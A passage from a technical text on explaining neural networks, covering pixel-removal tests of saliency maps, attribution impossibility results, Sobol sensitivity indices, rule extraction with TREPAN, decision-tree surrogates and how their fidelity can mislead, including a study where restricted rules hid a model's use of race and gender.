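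The new networks were surprisingly accurate with few pixels. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the original network was right 76.7% of the time. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a new network was still right 63.5% of the time. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain derivatives, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones. SmoothGrad did no better, though it takes many times as long. Two variants of SmoothGrad did beat random removal. One squares the derivatives before averaging them over the noisy copies, and the other uses their variance. This may be partly because positive and negative derivatives no longer cancel, as they did in the mean derivative of $x_2$ in the previous section.

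These results count against using the maps to find the pixels that contain the most information about the class. They are less conclusive about the original network because the new network, like a model retrained without one feature, can learn to use whatever information remains. If a map correctly shows that the original network recognises cars by the front wheel, the new one can switch to the back wheel. Removing pixels can also add information. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise.

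### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that some methods can fail no matter how carefully someone applies them. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model.

Suppose two models each use only one feature, an applicant's income $x$, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Every complete method gives income a score of 1 in both models, because the applicant's output differs from the baseline output by 1. But a slightly higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

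Anyone who sees only the score must give the same advice in both cases. If they always say that more income will help, they are right about every model like A and wrong about every model like B. If they say it half the time, they are right about half of each. No rule based on the score does better than guessing in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend the argument to many features and apply it to several tasks, including advising people how to get a different decision and checking whether a model ignores a feature near a given input. The result requires a class of models flexible enough to include both kinds of behaviour, as most classes of neural networks are.

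The theorem doesn't cover plain derivatives, because they aren't complete. At $x = 1$, the derivative is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, which correctly predicts the effect of a small change in each model. The theorem also doesn't show that complete methods are useless for comparing an input with a baseline. In the one-feature example, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of moving from the baseline to the applicant's income. Finally, the theorem doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like model B. Someone who knows that a model's output always rises with income can use the score to give good advice.

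Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing it directly by running the model. For a question about one change, such as an extra 1,000 of income, this means running the model twice, with and without the change, which is simple sensitivity analysis as it was done before the later refinements.

### Sobol indices for images

Estimating Sobol indices for all the pixels in an image takes far more runs of the network than computing a saliency map. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With two sets of 1,000 random inputs, the standard procedure takes 1,000 · (150,528 + 2) runs, or about 150 million. At 1,000 images per second, this would take almost 42 hours. A saliency map for the same image takes one forward and one backward pass.

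The result would also be of little use. The procedure draws each pixel independently, so the images would look like television static instead of photographs.

Analysts can reduce the computation by treating regions of the image as features. An 8 × 8 grid has 64 regions, so the same procedure takes 66,000 runs, or about a minute. *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos* (Bahr, Poßner and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier method that estimates Sobol indices for regions and outperformed Grad-CAM in its developers' tests. Such indices help in cases like the car with two wheels, where covering one region at a time has no effect. But covering or blurring regions still produces unusual images.

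Bahr and colleagues avoid regions altogether and vary the conditions under which someone might take the photograph. They tested a network that sorts photographs of welds into good ones and five kinds of defects. They made 1,000 versions of one photograph with random brightness, rotation and tilt, and recorded the network's outputs. They then fitted a polynomial to these outputs and calculated the Sobol indices from its coefficients. The variance of the output divides as follows:

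| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 0.370 |
| Brightness alone | 0.171 |
| Tilt and brightness together | 0.162 |
| Rotation alone | 0.110 |
| Tilt and rotation together | 0.096 |
| All three together | 0.061 |
| Brightness and rotation together | 0.030 |

Tilt is involved in about 69% of the variance, and interactions account for about 35%. An engineer can use this to fix the camera's angle before working on the lighting. However, the numbers describe a single photograph, and they depend on how far each input was varied. Brightness varied from complete darkness to twice the original level, while tilt varied by up to 20 degrees either way. With a narrower range for tilt, brightness might have ranked first.

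Bahr and colleagues' second test used a network that checks whether workers at BMW have attached the right emblem to a car. They took 100 real photographs at different angles and light levels. Rotation alone explained 0.368 of the variance, brightness alone 0.229, and their interaction 0.403. Some of this interaction was unavoidable, because the light levels went down to 0 and an emblem's angle can't matter when it is too dark to see the emblem.

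*Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) also varies whole-image transformations, but measures their effect on activations inside the network. It argues that a few meaningful variables are much easier to analyse than thousands of pixels, which networks don't use in ways that match familiar concepts. The experimenter can also make these variables independent, as Sobol indices require, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related.

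The disadvantage is that someone has to think of the right variables first. Suppose that, in the training data, the photographs of bad welds all came from a camera with a scratched lens, and the network learned to detect the scratch. No sensitivity index for brightness, rotation or tilt would reveal this. A saliency map might at least show a bright spot where the scratch is.

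## Can a deep network be rewritten as a tree or a list of rules?

Saliency maps and sensitivity indices describe parts of a network's behaviour but leave the network itself unreadable. A more ambitious idea is to translate the trained network into a tree or a set of rules that gives the same answers, and read that instead. Researchers began working on this, under the name rule extraction, in the late 1980s, with networks that were tiny by today's standards. Some looked at the weights and wrote rules for each unit. Others ignored the weights, had the network label many inputs, and trained a tree on those labels.

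### Reading rules off the weights

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, works through a single unit with five yes-or-no features. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the unit switches on if the weights of the true features add up to more than 9. Suppose the features are a steady job, a home, savings, a landline and a missed payment, and "on" means that the bank approves the loan. Three rules describe this unit exactly:

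1. If the applicant has a job, a home and savings, approve.
2. If the applicant has a job, a home and no missed payment, approve.
3. If the applicant has a job, savings and no missed payment, approve.

The second rule holds because a job and a home add up to 10. Savings could only raise the sum, and a landline has no effect, so the unit is on regardless of the other features. Without the condition about missed payments, the sum could fall to 6, and the rule would be false.

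A program can find such rules by trying combinations of conditions, but there are many combinations. A rule can require a feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so $n$ features allow $3^n$ rules. That is 243 for five features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. For a single unit, the sign of each weight shows whether the feature raises or lowers the unit's input, which cuts the number to $2^n$, or about a million for twenty features.

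In a network with hidden layers, the usual approach was to treat each hidden unit as either on or off, write rules for it in terms of the units below, and then combine all the rules. But hidden units often have intermediate activations, so the combined rules can be wrong. Suppose three hidden units, each with an activation of 0.6, feed an output unit with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. Rounding the activations to 1 gives a sum of 3, which turns the output unit on, but the actual sum is 1.8, so it stays off.

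Some groups avoided this by changing the training so that units behaved more like switches or the weights clustered around a few values. Craven objects that the rules then describe a different network from the one that predicted best. He adds that a trained network often spreads one concept over many hidden units, so a rule for a single unit may not mean much. And the number of rules grows with the number of units, even if the larger network computes nothing more complicated.

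Other methods tested each candidate rule against the whole network. They fixed the features that the rule mentions, let the others take any value, and calculated the range of possible activations in each layer. The test never accepts a false rule, but it can fail to confirm a true one because it treats hidden units as independent. For example, if two hidden units both copy the same feature and the output is their difference, the output is always 0. But the method uses only the range of each unit, 0 to 1, so it calculates an output range of −1 to 1.

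Even when these searches succeeded, they often produced too many "if A and B and C" rules to understand. One reason may be that rules of this form are a long way to express a count. For example, the loan unit's three rules can be written as one: "approve if the applicant has a job and at least two of the following: a home, savings, no missed payment". A condition of the form "at least $m$ of these $n$" is called an m-of-n test, and it suits units that add up evidence.

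### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree much as CART or C4.5 does, but trains it to predict a network's output instead of the true outcome. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, which labels any input it is given. It doesn't need the network's weights, so it works on any model that produces labels.

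Ordinary tree programs run out of data as the tree gets deeper. With 300 patients and four yes-or-no questions on each path, the average leaf has only about 19 patients. TREPAN generates more patients and uses the network to label them. In the experiments, it had at least 1,000 cases, real and invented combined, before choosing each question. Each invented case must match the answers on the path so far. If the path requires "over 60" and "at least one of chest pain or high blood pressure", the program picks values that meet both conditions and draws the remaining features at random, in proportion to how often each value occurs in the training data.

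Drawing each feature independently can produce impossible cases, such as the pregnant men that Hooker and Mentch warned about. The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis reduces this problem by recalculating the frequencies at lower nodes from the training cases that reach them. After a split on sex, for example, the male branch has no pregnancies to draw from. But fewer training cases reach the lower nodes, so the program uses the new frequencies only if a statistical test shows that they differ from those higher up. Craven preferred realistic cases to ones spread evenly over all possible inputs because he did not expect a short tree to match the network everywhere, and thought it better to match it where real cases are likely to occur.

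TREPAN also decides which part of the tree to extend next. For each unfinished node $n$ it calculates

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is measured on those cases alone. If 40% of cases reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, the score is 0.04. A node with 10% of the cases and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends that one first. If someone stops the program after ten questions, it has probably spent them where they help most.

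Each question can be an m-of-n test. The program finds the best question about a single feature, then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one. For example, "at least 2 of A and B" might become "at least 2 of A, B and C" or "all 3 of A, B and C". The program keeps a change if the new test separates the network's labels better. The same feature can't appear in two m-of-n tests on one path, partly because generating a case that satisfies several overlapping tests can be very hard.

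A branch ends when the network seems to give every case that reaches it the same label. With a target of 95% purity and 95% confidence, the formula in Craven's thesis requires $1.645^2 \cdot 0.95/0.05 \approx 52$ cases, all with the same label. If the network labels even one of them differently, the branch may get another question. The user also sets a maximum tree size, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

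Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four classification problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence (promoters and protein-coding regions), and telling the party of members of Congress from their votes. They measured everything on cases that they had not used for training:

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
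|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The trees that imitated the network predicted the true outcomes better than trees that C4.5 learned from the same training data. The difference was statistically significant on every dataset except promoters. The network's labels contain mistakes, but TREPAN could get an unlimited number of them, and the network had already smoothed out some of the noise in the training data. C4.5 had only the training data itself, which in the heart dataset meant fewer than 300 patients with noisy outcomes.

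Comparing tree sizes somewhat favors TREPAN, because an m-of-n test takes longer to read than a question about one feature. Counting every condition inside the tests raises the size of TREPAN's protein-coding tree from 10 to 36, which is still far below C4.5's 155. On promoters, TREPAN's tree has 23.8 conditions and C4.5's has 11.2. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not test the trees on people.

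The promoter results also show how much accuracy and fidelity can differ. The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them was right each time. The network was three percentage points more accurate, so it was right and the tree wrong in about 8.7% of all cases, while the reverse was true in about 5.7%. The tree predicts promoters fairly well, but it fails to reproduce more than half of the network's errors.

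These networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. The experiments therefore show that a small tree can come close to a small network on a table of meaningful features, but not that the same holds for a deep network.

### Soft trees and neural-backed trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017) tried the idea on the MNIST digits in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. A tree that tests one pixel at a time does badly on these images. At each question, their tree instead computes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels and passes it through a sigmoid to get the probability of going right. Each leaf holds a probability for each of the ten digits. Because every step is smooth, the whole tree can be trained at once, like a network.

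A soft tree of depth 8 trained on the true labels correctly classified at most 94.45% of the test images, while a convolutional network reached 99.21%. When Frosst and Hinton trained the tree to match the network's output probabilities, its accuracy rose to 96.76%, which closes about half of the gap. The probabilities contain more information than the labels. For a sloppy 4, the network might output 70% for 4 and 30% for 9, from which the tree can learn that the image is a borderline case.

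The tree still makes errors, and it is also hard to read. A tree of depth 8 has 255 questions, each with 784 weights and a bias, for a total of about 200,000 parameters. That is 15 times as many as the small digit network in the first section has. Displaying a question's weights as an image sometimes shows that it separates, say, 3s from 8s. But following an image down a single path still means adding up 784 products eight times.

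Neural-backed decision trees, which Wan, Dunlap and colleagues introduced in *NBDT* (2020), lose much less accuracy because they keep the network. The last layer of an image network has one list of weights for each class, and similar classes tend to have similar lists. The method groups the most similar classes step by step into a tree, so cats and dogs might be on one branch and cars and trucks on another. To classify a photograph, the network computes its activations as usual up to the last layer, and the tree compares them at each question with the average weights of the two branches. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such a tree and the original network each classified about 97.6% of test images correctly.

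This tree shows that the photograph went first to a branch that seems to contain animals and then to "cat". In effect, the tree rewrites only the network's last layer, so it doesn't explain why the network's activations looked like those of an animal. The layers that computed those activations are as opaque as before.

### Imitating a network around one input

A simple model, called a surrogate, can also be trained to copy the network's behaviour only near a single input. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It makes many slightly changed copies of the input, records the network's output for each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and trains the surrogate on the results. The surrogate is usually linear, but it can also be a tree.

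Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured how closely such surrogates follow a network with four hidden layers of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. They used

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \big(f(x_j)-g(x_j)\big)^2}{\sum_j \big(f(x_j)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

where $f$ is the network, $g$ is the surrogate, the $x_j$ are the changed copies and $\bar f$ is the network's average output on them. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The last column of the table is for their own method, which turns the tree into a soft tree and trains it further:

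| Dataset | Linear | Tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On the wine data, a tree accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the network's output, even in the neighbourhood of a single wine. A linear surrogate does better than the tree on diabetes and Ames housing, presumably because the network is nearly linear around most inputs in those datasets, and a tree can only approximate a slope with a series of constant steps.

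In a separate test, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos trained networks with increasing numbers of hidden layers. They report that the tree's fidelity levelled off or fell once the network had two or three hidden layers, and that the linear surrogate's $R^2$ often dropped below 0.2 with three or more. Their soft tree performed much better as depth increased. These results fit the idea that deeper networks have more intricate surfaces even close to one input, but the evidence is weaker than the description suggests. The network in the main comparison above has four hidden layers, yet no linear surrogate has an average $R^2$ below 0.24. Small datasets such as Iris, which has 150 flowers, hardly need a deep network, and some of the extra complexity may come from overfitting.

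How the method draws the changed copies also matters. In the same study, a variant called GLIME kept a linear surrogate but drew the copies differently, and it scored 0.913 on Ames housing, well above the soft tree.

### Exact copies

All these surrogates are approximate. An exact copy, which gives the same output as the network for every input, always exists if the network consists of ReLUs. The network for recognising cars in the previous section had a single ReLU:

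$$f = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

This can be written as a tree with a single test of whether $x_1 + x_2$ is less than 1. If it is, the output is $x_1 + x_2$. Otherwise, the output is 1. In a larger network, once we know which ReLUs are on, the output is a linear formula in the inputs. We can therefore build a tree that tests whether the first unit is on, then the second, and so on through the layers, with a linear formula at each leaf. Aytekin made this argument in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022).

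The tree can be too large to read. Each ReLU adds a question to every path, so $N$ of them can produce up to $2^N$ leaves. If the 32 hidden units in the first section's digit network are ReLUs, its tree could have up to 4.3 billion leaves, though the real number is smaller because some combinations of active units can never occur. The questions are also no easier to read than the network, because each one is about a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Following a path to its leaf takes at least as much arithmetic as running the network, so rewriting the network as a tree doesn't make it more transparent.

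If each split in the tree can only compare one feature with a threshold, an exact copy of the network may not exist. A single unit can check whether an applicant's debts exceed half of their income. The boundary for that check is a sloping line, which, as we saw, such a tree can only approximate with a staircase.

With yes-or-no features, an exact tree always exists, because a tree can test every feature. But it may be enormous. Suppose a unit has 21 yes-or-no features, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 10.5. The unit is on if at least 11 features are true, so it computes a majority vote. As with the committee vote in the third section, a tree that tests one feature at a time can stop only once it has found 11 that are true or 11 that are false.

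To count the leaves, take one where the answer is "on". The path to it contains 11 yeses and at most 10 noes, and it ends with the eleventh yes. If we add noes at the end until there are 21 answers, we get a sequence with exactly 11 yeses. Each such sequence comes from exactly one leaf, because we can recover the path by cutting the sequence off after the eleventh yes. The number of "on" leaves is therefore the number of ways to place 11 yeses in 21 positions:

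$$\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$$

By symmetry there are just as many "off" leaves, which makes

$$2\binom{21}{11} = \binom{22}{11} = 705{,}432$$

leaves in total. With three features, the formula gives $\binom{4}{2} = 6$, and we can list them: yes-yes, yes-no-yes, no-yes-yes, no-no, no-yes-no and yes-no-no.

This is the smallest possible tree. Testing the features in a different order, even one chosen separately on each branch, doesn't shrink it, because the features all play the same role. Rules don't help much either. If every rule has to predict "on" and lists features that must be true, we need one rule for each set of 11 features, or 352,716 rules. Yet an m-of-n test expresses the whole function in one line, as "at least 11 of these 21". The tree is so large because the unit adds up evidence, while the tree can test only one feature at a time.

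The same example shows that rewriting a collection of trees as a single tree can make it far larger. Suppose 21 trees decide by majority vote, each with one question about a different feature. Together they have 42 leaves, but the smallest single tree that can replace them has 705,432. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal and Schiffer, 2020) describes a way to find the smallest single tree that reproduces an ensemble exactly. Vidal and Ferry include compressing a model without changing its behaviour among the tasks that exact optimisation can address, but they warn about scale in general.

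### Approximate copies

An approximate copy only has to agree with the network on most of the cases that occur, so how large it must be depends on the data as well as the network. The majority example therefore doesn't show that a useful approximate copy has to be large.

The tree with six leaves tests three of the 21 features and outputs their majority. If each feature is true or false at random, like a coin toss, this tree matches the full vote only 63% of the time. Testing 11 features raises that to 77%, but the tree then needs 924 leaves. The features might instead usually agree, with each one 90% likely to be true in half of the cases and 90% likely to be false in the other half. The tree with six leaves then matches the full vote 97% of the time, even though the unit has not changed.

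Real features often overlap like this. People with high incomes tend to own homes, have savings and pay their bills, so a few questions may provide most of the information that a long sum would. This probably helps explain why TREPAN's trees did so well with about ten questions. But a tree that relies on the overlap will fail when the features no longer occur together, so matching the network on typical cases isn't enough to make the tree a trustworthy account of it.

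### Which functions have shallow trees?

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when small trees can imitate a classifier for any data it might meet. They start with a classifier $c$ that says yes or no to each input and a collection of simple questions that the tree may ask. If inputs follow a distribution $P$, the error of a tree $T$ is the probability that the two disagree:

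$$L_P(T,c) = P\big(T(x)\neq c(x)\big)$$

They measure a tree's size by its depth. Provided the collection of questions isn't too flexible, they prove that exactly one of the following holds:

1. For some distribution, no tree gets the error below a certain level.
2. Trees can get the error as low as anyone likes under every distribution, but no limit on the depth that depends only on the error works for all distributions.
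3. There is one fixed depth that is enough for every distribution and every level of error.

"Not too flexible" means the questions have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points they can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. Questions that compare one feature with a threshold also have a finite VC dimension.

Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a classifier that labels points on a flat surface by whether they are inside a disk. In their example of the first case, the tree may only use vertical lines, so it can't tell a point inside the disk from one directly above it. If half of the data is at the centre of a disk with radius 1 and the other half is two units straight up, every such tree is wrong on half of the data.

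A tree that can use lines in any direction can surround the disk with a polygon and add sides until the error is as small as required. But the number of sides it needs depends on where the data lie. If all the points lie very close to the circle, some just inside and some just outside, a polygon that was good enough for evenly spread data misclassifies many of them. The closer the points are to the circle, the more sides the polygon needs. Since there is no limit to how close they can be, the disk is an example of the second case.

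For the third case, suppose no data ever fall in a thin ring around the disk. A polygon that fits inside the ring then makes no errors, wherever the other points are. The number of sides it needs depends only on the ring. If the ring lies between radius 1 and radius 1.1, a regular octagon fits, so eight questions are always enough. If the ring is a tenth as wide, the polygon needs 23 sides, and if it is a hundredth as wide, 71.

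Surprisingly, the theorem leaves no case between the second and third. Bressan and colleagues prove that if a limit on depth holds for all distributions, even one that grows by one question each time the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is halved, then a constant depth is enough. For more flexible collections of questions, they prove a weaker version in which the depth grows at most with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. They don't know whether a constant depth would be enough there too.

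Which case applies depends on the tree's questions as much as on the classifier. If the questions can use weighted sums, a unit that compares debts with half of income belongs to the third case, since one question copies it exactly. If they can only compare single features with thresholds, the unit belongs to the second case, because applicants can lie arbitrarily close to the sloping line. A ReLU network that gives yes-or-no answers also belongs to the third case when the questions can use weighted sums, as the construction with one question per unit shows.

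That already suggests that the third case guarantees little in practice. "Constant" means only that the depth doesn't change with the data or the error, and the constant may be huge. The majority vote over 21 features is also in the third case, since 21 questions are always enough, but its exact tree has 705,432 leaves. The theorem also allows a different tree for each distribution, so a tree that works for one bank's customers may fail for another's.

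Bressan and colleagues don't address how to find the tree, or how many labelled inputs and how much time that would take. Finding good trees is hard even for tables with a few dozen features, as the solvers in the second section showed. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the tree that a particular trained network needs. An exact tree exists for a network that classifies photographs, but the obvious construction is astronomically large. Nobody yet knows whether a much smaller tree would agree with the network on nearly all real photographs. The attempts on images so far have either lost accuracy or kept most of the network.

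### Copying a tree with a network

Conversely, a network can copy a tree without becoming too large. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a known construction with two hidden layers of threshold units. The first layer has one unit for each question in the tree. The second has one for each leaf, which switches on when all the answers match the path to that leaf. The loan tree, with three questions and four leaves, becomes a network with seven hidden units.

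*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) shows that a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs can't exactly reproduce a decision tree if the total size of its weights is limited, even with unlimited units. Common training methods tend to limit that total. Suppose a tree outputs 0 for everyone under 25 and 1 for everyone else. ReLUs can only approximate this jump with a steep ramp. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a tenth of a year has a slope of 10 per year, and a narrower ramp needs a steeper slope and larger weights. An exact jump would need infinite weights. Kumar proves this for trees with any number of features, using Radon total variation, a measure of how large the weights must be. Replacing each question in the tree with a ramp or a sigmoid generally leaves this measure infinite once the tree tests more than one feature. Blurring the whole function makes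 it finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

The difficulty disappears if the network only has to match the tree's decisions. A network can output a person's age, with no steep ramp, and the decision is yes when that output is at least 25. Kumar constructs a similar smooth score for a box in any number of dimensions, using finite weights and a fixed cutoff that recovers the box exactly. A shallow network can therefore make the same decisions as a tree even when its scores look nothing like the tree's output. These results limit how well shallow networks can copy trees, but they imply nothing about how large a tree must be to copy a network.

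## How far can a tree that imitates a network be trusted?

In the first section's bank example, the network refused everyone under 25, the surrogate tree refused everyone who rented, and in the bank's records these were the same people. Real features rarely overlap so completely. Suppose instead that age and housing line up for 95% of 1,000 applicants:

| | Rents | Owns a home |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 175 | 25 |
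| 25 or older | 25 | 775 |

The tree and the network now agree on 950 applicants, so the tree's fidelity is 95%. The tree is wrong about every applicant whose two features conflict, which means all 25 young homeowners and all 25 older renters. Someone who sees only the 95% can't tell that the errors fall on these two groups.

The tree also misleads people whose result it predicts correctly. A 22-year-old renter who reads it would think that buying a home would help. Buying one would change the tree's prediction to approval, but the network would still refuse them. Of the 200 people the network refuses, the tree gives the wrong reason for 175 and the wrong prediction for the other 25.

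Fidelity can also change even if both models stay the same. If the bank opens a branch in a city where 60% of older applicants rent, and the other proportions stay the same, then out of every 1,000 applicants the tree wrongly predicts refusal for 480 older renters. Adding the 25 young homeowners brings the total to 505 errors, and fidelity falls to 49.5%.

A program that could split on age would, because age separates the network's decisions perfectly. It would split on housing instead if someone had removed age from the table, or if the network inferred age from something the table lacks, such as the wording of a letter. An analyst who can run the network can catch the error by changing only an applicant's housing and seeing that the decision never changes. Testing the tree on invented cases would also help. If age and housing vary independently, with 20% of applicants under 25 and 20% renting,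 the tree and the network agree on only 68% of cases. But as with TREPAN, independent draws can also produce cases that never occur, and a tree may then score poorly because of disagreements that don't matter.

### What a surrogate leaves out

A surrogate can also miss whatever made the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.92 against the network, which most people would consider high. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 but the surrogate scored only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data.

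The surrogate understandably did worse than the network, because it left out everything nonlinear. It also did worse than the other linear model, and the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 probably comes from errors in the network that the surrogate copied. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, then with enough data the best linear imitation of the network would be the same as the best linear fit to the costs. TREPAN's trees, by contrast, predicted outcomes better than trees trained directly on the data, so learning from a network can make predictions better or worse.

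Eshbaugh also tested what happens outside the training data. He trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of homes by income, fitted a linear surrogate, and compared the two on the poorest and richest tenths. These are typical errors (root mean square) in predicting the price:

| Homes | Fidelity ($R^2$) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
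| Poorest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

On the poorest tenth, fidelity fell by more than half, although the network was nearly as accurate as before. On the richest tenth, fidelity stayed the same, but the network became so inaccurate that the surrogate was more accurate than it was. A high fidelity score therefore doesn't show that the network is still accurate. These surrogates were linear models, but the same problem can arise with a tree, since its fidelity is also measured against the network's predictions rather than the true values.

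### Different trees from the same model

As Section 3 described, a small change in the data can produce a quite different tree. This also happens when a tree learns from another model's outputs, but then the analyst can generate as many labelled cases as needed. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) studied how many cases it takes before the tree stops changing.

Their program makes new cases by adding small random changes to real ones and gets the original model's prediction for each. It then finds the question with the lowest Gini impurity and estimates, for each other question, the probability that it would have a lower impurity in a fresh sample. If the sum of these probabilities is too high (above 10% in their experiments), the program generates more cases before it chooses a question.

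Two questions with nearly equal impurities take many cases to tell apart. The random variation in the comparison shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a gap one tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many cases. If 10,000 cases are enough to separate two questions whose impurities differ by 0.01, a difference of 0.001 takes a million.

Zhou and colleagues tested the program on artificial data with five features. They trained one random forest, then built 100 trees to imitate it, each from newly generated cases. They repeated this with limits of 10,000, 100,000 and a million cases per question. The trees became more alike as the limit rose, but all 100 had the same structure only at the million-case limit. On average, the trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time, and this hardly changed with the limit. An analyst who checked only fidelity would therefore not have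 noticed that another run could give a different tree.

The artificial data followed a rule that was itself almost a tree, which should have made it easy to imitate. On real data, *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) repeated the procedure 100 times with a maximum depth of 3 and found no stable tree structure for a breast cancer dataset. It suggests this happens because each question depends on the ones before it, so the chances of a different choice add up. Although the paper was promoting a rival method, its explanation fits how trees grow.

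Counting different structures may exaggerate the problem, because some trees with different structures may sort every case into the same groups, as in a Rashomon set. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) therefore runs a separate set of cases through two trees and compares the groups. This is a better test for someone who wants to know which applicants the model treats alike.

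Whether instability matters also depends on the tree's purpose. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the tree replaces the original model, its path explains how it reached a prediction, even if chance determined some of its questions. If the tree is meant to explain the original model, another run should give the same explanation. But a stable tree may still misrepresent the network. In the bank example, a program that can't use age in its questions might select housing every time, however many cases it generates.

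### Rules that hid race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether someone could exploit the gap between fidelity and faithfulness to make a biased model look acceptable. They used records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail and asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender were the features that most students wanted to exclude, and the features they most wanted to include were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

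Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. One of its rules classed African American men who didn't pay rent as risky. The model was a set of if-then rules so that some students could later read it, but the program that produced the surrogates had access only to the model's outputs. The program produced three surrogates, which were also sets of rules, with restrictions on which features they could use.

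In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
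| Rules with the wanted features but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All the students judged the same model, and the surrogates' fidelity differed by less than two percentage points, so neither the model nor the fidelity can explain why trust varied so much. The students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. They had been warned that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most still trusted rules that left out race and gender. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference between roughly one in ten and eight in ten is unlikely to be chance.

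The misleading rules could match the model so closely because other features carried much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such overlap is generally enough to allow a close match. Suppose the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with a biased model on 1% of cases, and a second complex model, which can't use race, also disagrees with the biased model on 1%. Suppose also that leaving race out of a surrogate for the second model raises the surrogate's disagreement with that model by 1 percentage point. Then there is a surrogate without race that disagrees with the biased model on at most 1 + 2·1 + 1 = 4% of cases.

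Someone has to restrict the features deliberately to produce such rules, but may do so for innocent reasons. A bank that isn't allowed to use race in its decisions might also remove it from the data it uses to train a surrogate. The surrogate then can't contain a rule about race, even if the original model's decisions depend on it.

Letting people ask questions seemed to help. Six other students could explore different surrogates, for instance by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish how well this works. The approach also depends on whether the user thinks of the right question and whether the tool has access to the relevant feature.

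### Should high-stakes decisions rely on surrogates?

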